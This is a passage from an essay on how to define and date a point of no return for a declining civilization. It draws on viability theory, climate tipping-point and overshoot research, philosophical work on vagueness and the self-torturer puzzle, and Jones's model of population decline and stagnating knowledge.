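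Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, studies how to keep a changing system within chosen limits. The viability kernel is the set of starting states from which some course of action keeps the system within those limits, and the capture basin is the set from which some course of action brings it to a target. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) uses a version that allows for chance, in which the system only has to stay within the limits with a certain probability. If the target is an acceptable state, a declining civilization passes the point of no return when it leaves the capture basin for its U, T and β.

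Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, classify every state of a system by what management can still achieve from there. They picture humanity in a boat on a river with sunny and dark stretches. The current is what happens by default, and rowing is management. There are five main regions:

- Upstream: the crew can reach a shelter, where the boat stays in the sun without any rowing.
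- Downstream: the crew can no longer reach a shelter, but they can reach water where constant rowing keeps them in the sun.
- Eddies: the crew can return to the sun again and again but can't stay there.
- Abysses: whatever the crew do, they end up in a trench.
- Trenches: the water is dark, and the crew can never reach the sun again.

A civilization can move down this list but never up it, so there are several points of no return. After it leaves the upstream region, it can still prosper, but only through constant effort. In an abyss, life can still be good for a time although ruin has become unavoidable, much as in Bostrom's ephemeral realization. The way back may be unpleasant even upstream. From what Heitzig and colleagues call a lake, a civilization can reach a shelter only by passing through bad conditions, and it may prefer to keep making the effort needed to stay in good ones.

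One of their examples uses a model of Easter Island that Brander and Taylor published in 1998, in which a population lives off a forest that slowly regrows. The sunny states are those where the population is large enough and isn't falling too fast. Management means harvesting faster than usual to avoid famine. In one version, the islanders can double their normal harvest rate, and every state of the island is an eddy. In another, they can raise it by only 40%, and every state is an abyss or a trench. The forest grows the same way in both versions, so the islanders' ability to recover depends on how much they can raise their harvest rate.

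This classification has no deadline, so a route to safety counts however many centuries it takes. Heitzig and colleagues admit that the regions' borders would be somewhat vague in reality, because the line between desirable and undesirable states is too, but they maintain that the regions still differ in kind. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) redefines the regions using viability kernels and capture basins, which lets an existing algorithm map them. These methods work for small models, but van Zalinge and colleagues note that finding the borders becomes tedious in more than two dimensions.

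### Why restoring the old conditions may not be enough

In some systems, undoing the cause of a decline doesn't undo the decline. If fertiliser runoff turns a clear lake murky, for instance, the lake may stay murky after the runoff returns to its old level. This property is hysteresis, and a short equation shows how it works:

dx/dt = x − x³ + c

Here x is the condition of the system, c stands for outside conditions, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. When c is 0, the system can rest at x = 1, a good state, or x = −1, a bad one. It can also balance at x = 0, but the slightest push sends it towards one of the other two.

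As conditions slowly worsen and c falls from 0, the good state declines from x = 1 to about x = 0.58, then vanishes at the tipping threshold, c ≈ −0.385. Below that threshold only the bad state remains, and the system moves there. If people then restore c to 0, the system stays in the bad state, at x = −1. It leaves only when c rises above about +0.385, so people have to make conditions considerably better than they were before the decline began.

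Whether the system has passed a point of no return depends on how far people can raise c. If they can raise it to 0.5 and hold it there long enough, they can always bring the system back. If 0.3 is the most they can manage, a system that has settled into the bad state will stay there.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

A system that has crossed its threshold doesn't reach the bad state immediately. Suppose in the same equation the system is resting at x = 1 when c drops suddenly from 0 to −0.5, well past the threshold. It takes about 5 units of time for x to fall to 0. If people restore c to 0 before then, the system climbs back to the good state by itself, but if they act later, it slides to the bad one. If they can restore c only to −0.3, they have to do so within about 3.9 units.

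Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in a Changing Climate*, found the same effect in simple models of four parts of the climate. One was the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. They assumed its threshold was 4°C of global warming. In one simulation, warming exceeded the threshold by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The circulation collapsed from 9 million cubic metres of water a second to 2 million. In another, warming exceeded the threshold by 2°C but settled at 1.5°C after 1,150 years, and because this overshoot was shorter, the circulation weakened and then recovered.

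An approximate rule gives the limits of a safe overshoot. The system avoids tipping if

χ < 16τ²/t<sub>e</sub>²

where t<sub>e</sub> is the time the system spends beyond the threshold and τ measures how slowly it recovers from small disturbances. χ is the peak overshoot divided by the distance between the threshold and the level at which warming finally settles. In the Atlantic example that distance is 2.5°C, so χ is 0.4 for the smaller overshoot and 0.8 for the larger. Doubling the peak shortens the safe time by only about 29%, whereas doubling the time cuts the safe peak to a quarter.

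Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the point of no return for a slow system lies beyond its threshold. The distance depends on how slowly the system responds, how fast people can reduce warming, and the level at which warming settles. In these models, the ice cap and the Atlantic circulation can survive overshoots lasting centuries, but the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon can survive only overshoots lasting decades or even a few years.

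In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), the scientist Steven Lade worried that people might read the result as permission to do nothing for a century. Peter Cox, who co-wrote the study, concluded instead that trying to slow and reverse warming is always worthwhile. Cox's reading fits the models better, since every year beyond a threshold reduces the chance of a safe return.

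The models treat each part of the climate separately, and Ritchie and colleagues warn that connections between the parts could lower the overall threshold. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the study of overshoots to pairs of systems in which one affects the other. A civilization's farms, power grids and governments depend on each other in many directions, so a rule for isolated systems would be a poor guide to how long the civilization could safely stay beyond a threshold.

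### Dates from climate models

Climate researchers have gone further than anyone else in computing points of no return. Van Zalinge and colleagues start with a safe range of temperatures, a required probability of being in that range, and a set of possible cuts in greenhouse gases. The point of no return is the first year in which even the most drastic of these cuts fails. A cut can be defined as failing if the climate stays unsafe for longer than a chosen time, or if it is still unsafe in 2100.

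The first model was very simple and used a middling emissions scenario. With a tolerance time of 20 years and a required probability of 90%, the point of no return was 2088. Reducing the tolerance time to zero moved it to 2071, and extending it to 50 years moved it to 2116. Lowering the required probability to 80% moved it to 2127, and raising it to 99% moved it to 2058. This version had a tipping threshold, but a version without one still had a point of no return, in 2095. A system can therefore pass the point without a tipping threshold, because the available cuts work too slowly.

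The group then used a much more detailed model and required a 90% chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. Assuming people could directly control the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, the point of no return for the same emissions scenario was 2055. When people could control only their emissions, it was 2026. Most of the difference comes from the delay between cutting emissions and reducing the gas already in the air. Van Zalinge and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the exact years, because the model is highly idealised.

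In *The point of no return for climate action* (2018), Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues replaced it with a model that reproduces the average and spread of results from many leading climate models. They assumed emissions would grow by 1% a year until governments acted. The table gives their points of no return for limiting warming in 2100, with the target and required probability at the top of each column.

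| Action | 1.5°C, 67% | 2°C, 67% | 2°C, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable share rises 2 percentage points a year | 2018 | 2035 | 2022 |
| The same, plus large-scale removal of carbon dioxide | 2026 | 2042 | 2030 |
| Renewable share rises 5 percentage points a year | 2027 | 2045 | 2032 |
| All fossil emissions stop at once | 2034 | 2051 | 2038 |

For a 67% chance of meeting the 2°C target, the point of no return moves by 16 years between the slowest and fastest programmes. Aengenheyster and colleagues found that changing any one of the model's main parameters by 10% moved it by at most 8 years. The choice of programme can therefore matter more than a moderate error in the climate science. They add that their dates may be slightly too optimistic, partly because the calculation allows warming to exceed the target temporarily before 2100.

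A target can still be met after one of these dates has passed. Under the slowest programme, the point of no return for a 67% chance of meeting the 2°C target is 2035, but starting in 2040 would still give a 47% chance of meeting it and a 2% chance of meeting the 1.5°C target.

As of December 2026, the 2018, 2022 and 2026 dates in the table have all passed. They depended on projections from 2015, so they don't show what is possible now. A new calculation would have to use actual emissions and warming since then, and how fast governments can now replace fossil fuels.

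### What these models have that a civilization lacks

According to Aengenheyster and colleagues, a model can give a useful date only if it is realistic under many different scenarios, responds to what people control, runs quickly enough to test thousands of policies, and gives probabilities. No model of a whole civilization comes close to meeting these conditions.

Civilizational decline has no agreed measure. Climate researchers can compare the average surface temperature with a target that governments have agreed on, but the single "capacity" measure in this report's examples is invented. A real decline might combine better medicine with worse government and fewer engineers, and there is no agreed way to add these up. There are also no equations for recovery like those in climate models, which rest on physics that researchers can test separately. A theory of how a worldwide industrial civilization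 recovers has no past cases to test it on.

The most serious difference concerns U. Aengenheyster and colleagues assume that governments can raise the renewable share by the same amount each year however late they start. Van Zalinge and colleagues make a similar assumption in one of their calculations, and admit that it becomes unrealistic when the amount of greenhouse gas is very high. Such assumptions would be much worse for a declining civilization, because it is losing the teachers, machines, savings and working government that reform needs.

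This could make the date more than a century earlier. The first row of the earlier table assumed that reform would produce growth of 2% a year whenever it began. Suppose instead that the growth rate depends on the capacity left when reform starts, so that a civilization with half its original capacity could grow by only 1% a year. The last year in which reform could begin then moves from 197 to 84, when people still have 43% of what they started with. A worldwide civilization in that position could not bring in engineers and equipment from elsewhere, as a poor region could.

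## The sorites objection: no single step seems to end recovery

The dates in the last section all depended on someone choosing a set of interventions, a time limit and an acceptable chance of success. Without those choices, an old argument seems to show that a slow decline has no point of no return. It can be applied to the civilization that loses one percent of its capacity every year:

1. In year 0, the civilization can recover.
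2. If it can recover in any given year, it can still recover in the next, because one more small loss never turns a recoverable state into an unrecoverable one.
3. So it can recover in every year, including year 500.

The argument works just as well backwards:

1. In year 500, the civilization can't recover.
2. If it can't recover in any given year, it couldn't have recovered the year before, because one small loss fewer never makes the difference.
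3. So it could never recover, even in year 0.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains aren't a heap either.

Both versions rest on the same second premise, stated once forwards and once backwards. Anyone who thinks the civilization can recover in year 0 but not in year 500 has to reject this premise. It seems plausible only when we consider one step at a time. The logician George Boolos pointed out that premises of this kind also imply things nobody would accept, in this case that if the civilization can recover in year 0, it can recover in year 500. But rejecting the premise seems to require a last year in which the civilization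 can recover, which is also hard to believe.

### The date under three theories of vagueness

Epistemicists accept the sharp boundary. They think vague words have exact limits that nobody can discover, so the civilization has a last recoverable year (231, say), even though no historian could identify it. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, thinks such limits depend on how all the speakers of a language use a word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. This view keeps ordinary logic intact, but even epistemicists admit it is counterintuitive. It is hard to believe that English speakers have somehow settled that the last recoverable year was 231 and not 232.

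Epistemicism does give a useful reason not to ignore small probabilities. If the last recoverable year falls somewhere within a period of 200 years, each year has on average a 0.5% chance of being it. Rounding that down to zero is harmless for one year, but doing so for all 200 implies that the last recoverable year never comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* compares this to betting against every candidate in turn, which guarantees losing one of the bets. Critics doubt that people can have attitudes about where such a threshold lies. Hartry Field, for example, denies that a rational man can fear he has just crossed the threshold into old age.

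Supervaluationists think usage leaves the boundary unsettled. They count a vague sentence as true if it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. In the earlier example where reform produced growth of 2% a year, different time limits and required chances of recovery gave 41, 98, 197 or 272 as the last year to start reform. If these were the only reasonable readings, "the civilization can recover" would be true up to year 41, false after year 272, and neither in between. It would still be true that there is a last recoverable year, because every reading supplies one, but it would not be true of any particular year that it is the last.

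Many people find that hard to accept, since something normally exists only if some particular thing fits the description. If a language includes the word "definitely", supervaluationists also have to give up some familiar forms of argument in it, such as reductio ad absurdum. It is also vague which readings are reasonable, so years 41 and 272 are not sharp limits either.

Degree theorists let truth vary from 0 to 1. Suppose the truth of "the civilization can recover" falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 200 years. In a standard version of the theory, each one-year step of the sorites argument is 0.995 true, and 200 tiny errors add up to a completely false conclusion. This explains well why each step looks acceptable. The point of no return becomes a period during which it is increasingly true that recovery is impossible. But degree theorists have difficulty saying what could make a claim true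 to degree 0.62 and not 0.63. Halfway through the period, the contradiction "it can recover and it can't" would also be half true. Mark Sainsbury objects that the theory replaces one artificially sharp line with infinitely many.

Degrees of truth are easy to confuse with the probability of recovery. If a civilization has exactly a 50% chance of recovering, it is completely true that it has that chance. Degrees of truth matter only to whether a 50% chance is enough to say that the civilization "can recover".

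None of these theories accepts premise 2 as wholly true, so the objection fails on all of them. People grow old even though nobody can name the day it happens. But none of the theories helps anyone date the point of no return, and a government has no reason to wait for philosophers to choose between them.

### Vague words, hidden thresholds and missing interventions

The objection is persuasive partly because it treats three different situations as one. In a smooth decline, the only thing left to decide is what "able to recover" means. When people allowed 200 years for recovery and required a 50% chance of success, the last year to start reform was 272, when the chance was 50.06%. A year later it was 49.93%. Premise 2 is false at that step, although hardly anything changes. No possible inquiry could settle whether a 49.93% chance counts as being able to recover, so this is what the Stanford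 Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an absolute borderline case.

A threshold can also be sharp but in an unknown place. In the earlier equation with hysteresis, the good state vanished when outside conditions fell below about −0.385. People who didn't know that number might sincerely argue that one more small step couldn't matter, but one of the steps would take them past the threshold, however they described it. They might still have time to turn back after crossing it, as with climate overshoots. The question isn't merely verbal, because they could locate the threshold with better measurements. Similarly, one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the ribs, even though the question sounds unanswerable. The philosopher Israel Scheffler's warning against giving up an inquiry because a boundary looks vague applies strongly here.

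In other cases, asking whether a civilization "can recover" is incomplete without naming the reform, just as asking whether a man is tall is incomplete without saying compared with whom. As the earlier table of reforms showed, a civilization in year 250 may be too late for one reform but still in time for a faster one. Naming the reform may leave some vagueness, as "tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman" does, but two people who disagree may find that they had different reforms in mind.

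### The self-torturer

The objection does more harm when people use it to decide what to do. If no single year of neglect ends the possibility of recovery, there seems to be no reason to stop the neglect this year or in any other.

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined someone attached to an electrical device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (no current) to 1,000 (agony). Each week she can compare the settings and then turn the dial up by one in return for $10,000, but she can never permanently turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to her, so taking the money always seems sensible. By the end she is in such pain that she would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. Her preferences are circular, because she prefers each setting to the one before it but also prefers 0 to 1,000. Such preferences are irrational under standard theories of rational choice,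 although each one seems ordinary.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to environmental damage. She argues that even a completely united society could ruin its environment through steps whose individual effects are negligible, just as the self-torturer harms himself without being in conflict with anyone. People often explain pollution instead as a conflict of interest, in which the polluter gains and others suffer. In *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (University of Reading, 2026), the philosopher Luke Elson adds that governments face the same temptation as individuals. A small rise in one country's aviation taxes could lead to job losses while making almost no difference to the climate. Elson thinks climate change is harder than Quinn's puzzle, because some emissions are currently essential for food, energy and medicine.

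A civilization could decline in the same way even if no one meant harm and few people disagreed. Each year it might put off a few repairs, train slightly fewer engineers, and spend the savings on something people wanted more.

### Projects with no decisive step

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that reasonable steps can add up to an irrational whole. They compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book. No single hour of work is necessary, so an author can stop to read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but not if they always read one more.

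On their account, a vague project comes with one requirement and many permissions. The author must do enough work over the whole period to produce an acceptable book. At any given moment the author may work on it, even if reading another article would be better in isolation. An author who never finishes has acted irrationally overall, though not at any particular moment. Similarly, the self-torturer wants enough money and a life fairly free of pain, and she can stop at any point that gives her both.

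On this account, Tenenbaum and Raffman can treat a single offer differently from a series. In their example, someone offers Barry, who has back pain, $100,000 to take one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. He may reasonably accept, even if his pain is already as bad as the self-torturer's was at a setting where the self-torturer should have stopped. Similarly, a single emergency cut to a school budget may be sensible even though the fortieth annual cut of the same size isn't.

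They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who remembers none of his earlier choices and expects no later ones. He seems rational each time he turns the dial, but he ends up in the same agony. A civilization whose generations knew nothing of one another's cuts might likewise ruin itself without anyone acting unreasonably.

### Elson's shepherd

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that at least one step must have been a mistake. He borrows Richard Tuck's example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. One stone never makes the difference between a cairn and a pile, so the shepherd always seems free to rest a little longer. Eventually it is clearly too late to build the cairn, so his day has a point of no return even though no single minute of rest seems to cause it.

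In Elson's precise version of the example, a cairn needs 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour to move, and there are ten hours before dark. The finished cairn is worth 200 units of value to the shepherd, and he loses 4 units for each stone he moves, because he misses a television programme. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then start, for a net gain of 140. If he waits just one more half hour, he can't finish the cairn. When it is vague how many stones make a cairn, it is also vague which delay prevents him from finishing, but it is still not true that every delay is harmless.

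Elson gives the self-torturer exact numbers too. Each setting adds money worth 5 units, and her total pain is about 1.33 raised to the power of the setting. Moving from 9 to 10 adds about 4.3 units of pain, and moving from 10 to 11 adds about 5.8, so she should stop at 10. Real preferences are less exact, so they give a range of settings instead of a single best stopping point. If she stops outside that range, she has definitely done worse than she could have. Inside it, no setting is definitely better than another, so she should pick one.

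Elson admits that if two neighbouring settings feel exactly the same, it is still hard to see what could justify refusing the money. This problem matters less for a declining civilization, because its chance of recovery can fall whether or not anyone feels it.

*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects to Tenenbaum and Raffman on similar grounds. People who want to avoid pain usually want less of it, rather than some vague level that is low enough, so their aim is graded, not vague. Elson makes much the same distinction. The shepherd wants a cairn, which he will either have or not have, so once it is too late to build one he may as well watch television. The self-torturer wants less pain, so she should stop turning the dial however far she has gone. People in a declining civilization would much more plausibly care about both full recovery and how much survives than about full recovery alone.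 Every further loss would then matter both before and after the point of no return, whereas people who cared only about full recovery would have no reason to save anything after it.

### When small gains don't add up

Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a case that is harder for the standard theory to handle, in which every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent risk of cancer. Every choice is identical, so the standard theory seems to allow only always smoking or never smoking. Yet it hardly seems irrational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

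A government might similarly accept a 0.1% risk of permanent collapse every year in exchange for slightly higher living standards. Over 1,000 years, the chance of collapse would be about 63%. Defenders of the standard theory can reply that if each year's gain is worth a 0.1% risk, the accumulated gains are worth the accumulated risk. The disagreement is over whether small gains add up in this way. Many people would say that no number of small improvements in living standards could make up for permanently losing civilization. If so, perhaps each improvement is worth less than the one before, and the standard theory can be used to work out when to stop. Otherwise the gains don't add up at all, and Tenenbaum and Raffman are right that the mistake lies in the whole series.

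Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, also denies that expected value settles every problem of this kind. In some, no particular number of acts triggers the harm, because the outcomes are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal.

In her more recent proposal, described in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson, 2024), Andreou accepts that preferences between neighbouring settings can form a cycle, but thinks people can still rank broad categories such as "terrible" and "fantastic". Reason then requires them not to end up in a worse category than necessary. This fits slow decline well, because people can know that a working civilization is better than a ruined one without ranking year 231 against year 232.

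Budolfson is more sympathetic to the standard theory. He compares the self-torturer's best setting to the best level of a pollutant, beyond which any increase would do more harm than good. Since nobody could identify that setting in advance, he advises her to continue until she can tell she has passed it and then stop. To illustrate, he imagines a game in which someone secretly draws a number from 1 to 1,000. Each day, a player who stays in wins $10,000 if the drawn number is higher than the day's number, and otherwise loses $100. The player should stay in until the first loss.

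That advice is dangerous when going too far can't be undone. If the first loss wiped out all previous winnings, the best strategy would be to stop after day 500, before anything had gone wrong. A slow decline with a point of no return is more like this version of the game, because once people can tell they have passed the point, it is too late to stop.

Elson seems right that in most declines some of the steps were mistakes, even if nobody could say which. But Tenenbaum and Raffman are right that people can be justified in stopping without proving that the current year is decisive. Elson's article on climate policy adds a practical reason to keep to an agreed limit such as 2°C, even though a slightly different limit would have been just as reasonable. People who abandon a limit whenever one more step looks harmless will face the same temptation at the next limit.

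### Counting lost value without a category

Another response is to stop asking when the catastrophe happened. When Linch (2021) asked readers of an online forum for better definitions in *How would you define "existential risk?"*, Zach Stein-Perlman answered that anyone who wants precision should avoid the category and talk about lost expected value, since the category forces a yes-or-no answer even though the size of the loss is what matters.

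This works well for the decline in which the probability of recovery falls by 2% of its current level each year. If a future with recovery is worth 100 and one without it is worth 0, waiting from year 0 to year 1 lowers expected value by 2 points, and waiting from year 100 to year 101 lowers it by about 0.27. A government can compare those losses with the cost of acting sooner, without deciding whether the catastrophe came in year 35 or year 114. The sorites argument does not apply, because no one has claimed that any particular year is the last in which recovery is possible.

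The proposal removes the vague line, but the numbers are still uncertain. Much depends on the value of an unrecovered future, as the earlier table showed, and that value may be as vague as the word "recoverable". Expected value is the better guide to how much to spend on preventing decline, but governments still need points of no return to plan particular programmes. A ministry that has to order turbines ten years ahead, for example, must know when a recovery programme will stop being feasible, and it can't work that out from the total expected loss.

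Other participants defended the category. One thought it hardly mattered whether the threshold was 75% or 99% of humanity's potential, because people's estimates of the risk would change little. Another, William Kiely, wanted a deliberately fuzzy threshold, set low enough that a future nearly everyone would call wonderful would never count as a catastrophe. Both suggestions work best if few futures fall close to the threshold.

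### If few futures lie near the boundary

*Beyond Existential Risk* calls a strong form of that assumption Dichotomy. Dichotomy holds that possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and that nothing people do can move the future outside them. If that is true, a vague boundary between the clusters is harmless, because no possible future falls in the vague region.

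Dichotomy would also support Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that people acting for the good of everyone should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. To test the rule, *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effect of an action x, compared with a baseline action b, into two parts:

ΔEV<sub>x</sub> = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

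P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The first part, the existential impact, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, the trajectory impact, comes from making the future better or worse without a catastrophe. In the earlier example of the world government that prevents bioterrorism, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, so following Maxipok means taking an action whose total effect is −4.

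The same formula shows how a vague boundary can cause problems. Suppose a declining civilization has a 40% chance of full recovery, worth 100, a 20% chance of half recovery, worth 50, and a 40% chance of ruin, worth nothing. A reform would lower the chance of ruin to 30% and raise the chance of half recovery to 30%, increasing expected value from 50 to 55. The table shows how the formula describes this reform when half recovery counts as a catastrophe and when it does not.

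| Is half recovery a catastrophe? | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | +8.3 | −3.3 | +5 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the gain of 5 points disappears because the formula treats every catastrophe as worthless. Someone following Maxipok would find the reform excellent or pointless depending on how they classified half recovery. If half recoveries were impossible and the reform turned ruin into full recovery, this classification problem wouldn't arise.

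Bostrom suggests that good enough civilizations would be drawn towards the best possible future, which is also an argument for two clusters. On this view, a future that reached even 1% of the possible value would probably go on to reach 90%. One reason is that extra wealth does less and less for people's own comfort, so very rich societies might devote most of their resources to moral aims. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that some selfish desires have no natural limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, for example, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People's moral aims may also be mistaken, and they might spend their wealth on endless temples to a favoured god. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would be persuasive could avoid hearing them.

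The essay rejects two other defences of Dichotomy. One is that value has an upper limit and most reasonably good futures would come close to it. But suffering seems to have no such limit, so bad futures could vary enormously. The other is that the best use of resources is so much better than the rest that nearly every future without it is close to worthless. The essay is agnostic about this, but its point about different groups dividing the available resources still applies, so some futures could fall between the two clusters. People should also be uncertain whether Dichotomy is true, and averaging over that uncertainty usually puts some probability in the middle.

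These objections are convincing against Dichotomy, but a vague boundary could be harmless even if Dichotomy is false. There only needs to be a gap between the futures below the boundary and those above it, however much the futures above it vary. If Bostrom is right to expect that humanity will eventually either reach technological maturity or collapse beyond recovery, there might be such a gap in technology, but not in value, since a technologically mature civilization could still be cruel or mediocre. Whether a particular decline leaves many civilizations half recovered therefore depends on what is blocking their recovery. Hysteresis tends to push them towards one stable state or the other, while a slow loss of skills or resources could leave them almost anywhere in between.

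## Shrinking populations, lost knowledge and spent resources

Bostrom expects people to rebuild after almost any disaster, so a decline can be permanent only if something stops them from rebuilding. They might be too few, they might have forgotten how, or their ancestors might have used up the coal and ore that made the first industrial revolution possible. Of these obstacles, economists have studied the shortage of people most precisely, and one of their models has a calculable point of no return.

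### A ceiling on knowledge

In most theories of long-run growth, new ideas make people richer. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so a larger population, which has more ideas, makes each member better off. These theories usually assume that the population is steady or growing. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens if it shrinks. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to stay steady, but in the UN figures he used, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

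In the model, A is the stock of knowledge and N is the number of people, all of whom both work and have ideas:

dA/dt = αN<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here α sets the general pace of discovery, λ is less than one if people duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. The population falls at a constant rate η, so N = N<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−ηt</sup>. Dividing both sides by A<sup>1−β</sup> and integrating gives

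(A/A<sub>0</sub>)<sup>β</sup> = 1 + (βg<sub>0</sub>/λη)(1 − e<sup>−ληt</sup>)

where g<sub>0</sub> is the growth rate of knowledge at the start. The exponential term fades to nothing, so knowledge approaches a ceiling:

A*/A<sub>0</sub> = (1 + βg<sub>0</sub>/λη)<sup>1/β</sup>

If knowledge at first grows by 1% a year while the population falls by 1% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3, knowledge levels off at the cube root of 4, or about 1.6, times its starting level. Income per person rises in step with knowledge, so people end up about 60% richer while the population keeps shrinking. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

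The gain has a ceiling because a population that keeps shrinking can supply only a finite amount of research. If it shrinks by 1% a year, its total future research time equals what today's population would supply in 100 years at its current size. A population that stayed at that size would make the same 60% gain in 100 years and then continue to grow richer without limit, though more and more slowly. A small population can therefore keep getting richer, as long as it stops shrinking.

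The table shows how much the ceiling depends on the assumptions. In every row, knowledge at first grows by 1% a year.

| Assumptions about ideas | Yearly population decline | Ceiling | Years to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3, λ = 1 | 1% | 1.6 times | 49 |
| β = 3, λ = 1 | 0.5% | 1.9 times | 86 |
| β = 2, λ = 0.75 | 1% | 1.9 times | 73 |
| β = 2, λ = 0.75 | 0.5% | 2.5 times | 133 |
| β = 0 (ideas get no harder to find) | 1% | 2.7 times | 97 |
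| β = 0 (ideas get no harder to find) | 0.5% | 7.4 times | 252 |

Jones lists halfway times of 85 to 133 years, and about 250 years for the last case, beside his ceilings for a 1% decline, but these times are for a 0.5% decline. At 1%, growth runs out considerably sooner.

### When the best policy comes too late

In the second half of the paper, people choose how many children to have by dividing their time between earning and raising children, whom they value for their own sake. They ignore the ideas those children might have, because the ideas would mostly benefit strangers, and so they have fewer children than would be best even for their own descendants. Jones chooses numbers that make the population shrink by 0.5% a year if nobody intervenes. He then asks how the outcome would depend on when a government adopted the best possible policy, perhaps a subsidy for children.

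The answer depends on x = A<sup>β</sup>/N<sup>λ</sup>, which he loosely calls knowledge per person. In his units, knowledge grows at the rate 1/x, so x is 100 when growth is 1% a year and 400 when it is 0.25%. If the population grows at rate n, then

dx/dt = β − λnx

While the population shrinks, x, the amount of knowledge per person, keeps rising. If the government acts when x is 100 or 400, the population eventually grows by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43% a year, forever. Once x has passed about 1,020, when growth has slowed to 0.1% a year, the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. The policy encouraged larger families because more children would produce more ideas, but by then there is so much knowledge per person that another child's ideas add almost nothing to it.

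Jones doesn't say when this would happen, but the equation for x gives a date. Starting from growth of 1% a year, x reaches 1,020 after about 240 years, when 30% of the original population is left. Those people are about twice as rich as their ancestors were in year 0. They have suffered no disaster, and the only sign of trouble in their incomes is very slow growth. If the government acts slightly too late, the population still grows for a while, and under the best policy it starts to shrink again only when x reaches about 1,600. Incomes then rise another 31% before they stop growing.

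This is a rare case of a point of no return computed for a whole society, but nothing prevents people in year 300 from having three children each. The population growth needed to stop x from rising falls from 0.26% a year when x is 1,020 to 0.13% when x is 2,000, so recovery by that route gets easier as time passes. People in the model don't choose larger families because, given the model's weighting of children against consumption, they are no longer worth the trouble. Whether the date counts as a point of no return therefore depends on whether the available interventions include things people could easily do but see no reason to.

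The date is also extremely sensitive to the rate of decline. If the population shrinks by 0.3% a year instead of 0.5%, and the rest of the calibration stays the same, the model's threshold is almost 800 years away. If it shrinks by 0.6%, the best policy leads to the Empty Planet even if the government adopts it on the first day. Jones finds a similar result when he changes how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Demographers can't forecast birth rates two centuries ahead to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the model provides almost no evidence about when such a threshold would come, though it is good evidence that one could exist.

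### What could reverse the trend

In an interview for *Baby Bust* (Gilson, 2022), Jones said he was surprised to find almost no middle ground between endless growth and endless decline. But he rejected the word "collapse", because living standards in his model never fall, and said the slowdown was "not right around the corner".

His paper mentions several ways the model's predictions could be wrong. One is that groups with large families could become most of the population. Some ultra-Orthodox communities in Israel, for example, have had fertility rates above seven in recent decades. Suppose such a group starts as one person in a thousand and grows by 2% a year while everyone else declines by 0.5%. It makes up half the population after about 276 years, and the total population has been rising for some time by then. This objection is strong if the children stay in the group and keep its habits,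 which they may not do once the group is half of a rich society.

Another possibility, which Jones raised, is that AI could do the research. The ceiling exists because ideas come from people and the number of people is falling. If AI produced enough ideas, knowledge could keep growing whatever happened to the birth rate. This objection is much stronger in 2026, when AI systems already do original research. Jones also points out that if medicine reduced the death rate to zero, the population would grow even with very small families.

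The model is too optimistic because it assumes that knowledge is never lost. Jones notes that if knowledge wore away at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall. In the example with a 1% annual population decline and β = 3, if society lost even 0.1% of its knowledge every year, knowledge would peak in about year 142, at 34% above its original level. By about year 550 it would be back to its original level and still falling, with 0.4% of the original population left to stop the loss.

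### How few people would be too few

Spears and Geruso (2023) worry less about stagnation than about extinction. In *With a Whimper*, they argue that anyone who cares about the far future should want a complex global economy to last through the next few centuries, and a population large enough to withstand disasters that a small one could not. They say that fertility rates already normal in much of the world would shrink humanity faster, and to a lower level, than most people realise.

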